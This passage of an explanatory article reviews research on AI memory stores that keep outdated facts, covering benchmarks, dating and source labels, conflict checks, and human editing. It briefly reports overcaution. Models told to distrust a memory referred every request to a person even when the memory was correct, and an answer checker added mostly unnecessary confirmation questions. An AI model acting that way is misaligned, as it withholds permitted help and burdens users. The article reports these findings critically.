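| Question | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, consequence | GPT-5.4, same fact | GPT-5.4, consequence |
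|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92% | 69% | 35% | 9% |
| Misleading | 30% | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| Open | 71% | 55% | 29% | 17% |

Gemini did best of the models tested, with 55.2% overall. It usually recognized outdated facts when asked about them directly, but it often accepted questions that assumed those facts were still true. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Chao and colleagues also tested five memory systems, all running on the much older GPT-4o-mini. The best, LightMem, scored 17.8%. Its main problem was updating old entries rather than search, which found the new remark for 77.5% of the direct and misleading questions. When a new remark arrived, LightMem had the related old entry among its three closest matches 60.5% of the time, but it marked only 3.3% of those old entries for updating. The old and new entries then stayed in the store together, with nothing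 to show which was current.

Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who settled in Portland later mentions finding a desert scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. This is meant to show that the user has moved, but the user might be on vacation. In the cycling example, deleting the note about cycling would create a new error a few months later, once the user's broken leg has healed. It would be better to record that the user can't cycle for now.

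*When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) examines why open requests are so difficult. An answer can depend on an old fact without stating it. If a user has moved from Seattle to Austin, a list of weekend ideas may still be based on Seattle without mentioning where the user lives. When GPT-5.5 checked draft answers for outdated assumptions, it found the outdated fact in 88% of drafts for direct questions and 100% for misleading questions, but only 38% for open requests. Asking a model to check its answer for false statements will therefore miss many of these errors.

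### Dates, sources and checks

Adding a date to each sentence takes little effort and can work very well. When Murshed showed the models the year of each sentence, Qwen's accuracy with old versions still in the results rose from 32.7% to 98.3%, matching its accuracy without old versions. GLM's accuracy rose from 68.4% to 95.7%.

But the dates must be right, and they must reach the model. Mem0 returned no date for when a memory was valid. Another product, Graphiti, correctly marked most replaced facts as invalid when new ones arrived, but its standard search didn't use the marks. The current fact came first only 34.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the search used them. Dates also can't help if nobody has added the newer fact, as when Alice lost her administrator status in a conversation that the system had no record of.

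Overwriting old sentences avoids contradictions and roughly halved the size of the store in Murshed's test. However, if the system wrongly treats two facts as one, it destroys the sentence it overwrites. Marking old sentences as outdated instead keeps them recoverable. Murshed recommends against overwriting when the history itself matters, as in audits or disputed claims about a person.

Keeping the source and original wording of each sentence helps people check it, but a source label alone may not make a model more careful. In Kwon's test, models were given a memory that Alice was an administrator. Adding that a user had stated this made almost no difference to four of the five models, and labeling the memory as unverified didn't help two of them at all. Telling the models not to trust the memory stopped the wrong approvals, but they then referred every request to a person, even when the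 memory was correct.

Adding a second source did help. When the three models Kwon tested could also see a staff directory with Alice's real clearance, they all made the right decision every time. The directory was always correct, so the test doesn't show what would happen if both sources were doubtful. Schuster and colleagues found that models do favor some sources over others when two tables disagree. Source labels may therefore be more useful when a model can compare competing claims than when it has only one.

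A system can also look for conflicts whenever it stores something new. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that decides whether each related older entry is valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. It searches beyond the topic of the new remark, so news of a move can lead it to check notes about commuting. With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem scored 68.0% on the STALE questions, compared with 8.7% for the model alone. It was much better than the other systems at resisting misleading questions, but it answered only 32% to 43% of the open questions correctly, depending on the kind of scenario. The same researchers designed both the test and the prototype, so CUPMem may do less well on notes from other sources.

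Sun and He instead check the answer just before the user sees it. Their system lists what has changed about the user and compares the draft with each current fact. A program then confirms that the quotations supporting a change appear in the memory in the right order. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the drafts, this raised accuracy on the STALE questions from 39.5% to 73.6%. A version given all three questions about a scenario together scored 87.9%, but a real assistant wouldn't have that advantage. On a separate, harder set of 120 scenarios, the check produced no improvement.

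The check added about five seconds per answer on average. It also changed 80% of answers when there was no conflict, mostly by adding a question asking the user to confirm something. Three language models judged 56% to 94% of these questions unnecessary and 10% to 42% intrusive, depending on the model. A version that corrected answers but didn't ask questions changed only 3% of answers when there was no conflict and still scored 72.3%.

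For a small store such as the museum's, it seems better to start by checking new sentences as they arrive, because staff can review each proposed change once instead of relying on a correction to every answer. The ERASE results are a good reason to have a person approve deletions.

### The people who edit the store

There is much less evidence on how well people maintain these stores than on how well programs do. To fix an error, a user has to notice it and then trace it to a sentence. Someone who gets a poor commute plan may not think to look for an old note about cycling, and checking the summary won't help if it leaves the note out. A confident but false sentence is also easy to overlook, especially in a shared store where the reader may not know the truth.

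Correcting a system also takes time. At the pace of the eight people who corrected TeachMe, fixing 100 wrong answers would take more than six hours. People should be able to edit a note about themselves faster than they could repair a chain of reasoning about magnets, though removing a fact from ChatGPT can require searching five places.

Automatic summaries save effort, but users lose some control over the exact wording. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum, one user said they relied on individual saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer" and found the new summary very disruptive. This is a single complaint, but it shows that some people use stored sentences as precise instructions. OpenAI says users can switch back to the older list where that option is available.

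The user is the obvious editor of a personal memory, although other people may control whether it exists. Parents can manage supported memory settings on a linked teenager's ChatGPT account. In Claude, an organization's owners cannot read or edit members' individual memories, but if they turn memory off, Anthropic immediately deletes the memories of everyone in the organization. The system does not log members' individual edits, so an organization has no such record of who changed a sentence and when.

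Shared stores are harder to keep correct because two editors may disagree. Suppose one member of the museum's staff writes that it closes at nine on Fridays, and another changes this to eight. A system that always prefers the newest sentence will use the last edit. We can't tell from Murshed's results whether that is a good rule, since the newest fact in the main test was always the true one. Murshed also left out ambiguous updates and statements that retract earlier ones.

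The museum could let one person make the final decision on opening hours and require a reason for each change. Until that person decides, the store should keep both sentences, record who wrote each, and mark the closing time as disputed. The system could still tell visitors that the museum is open at seven, because that follows from both sentences.
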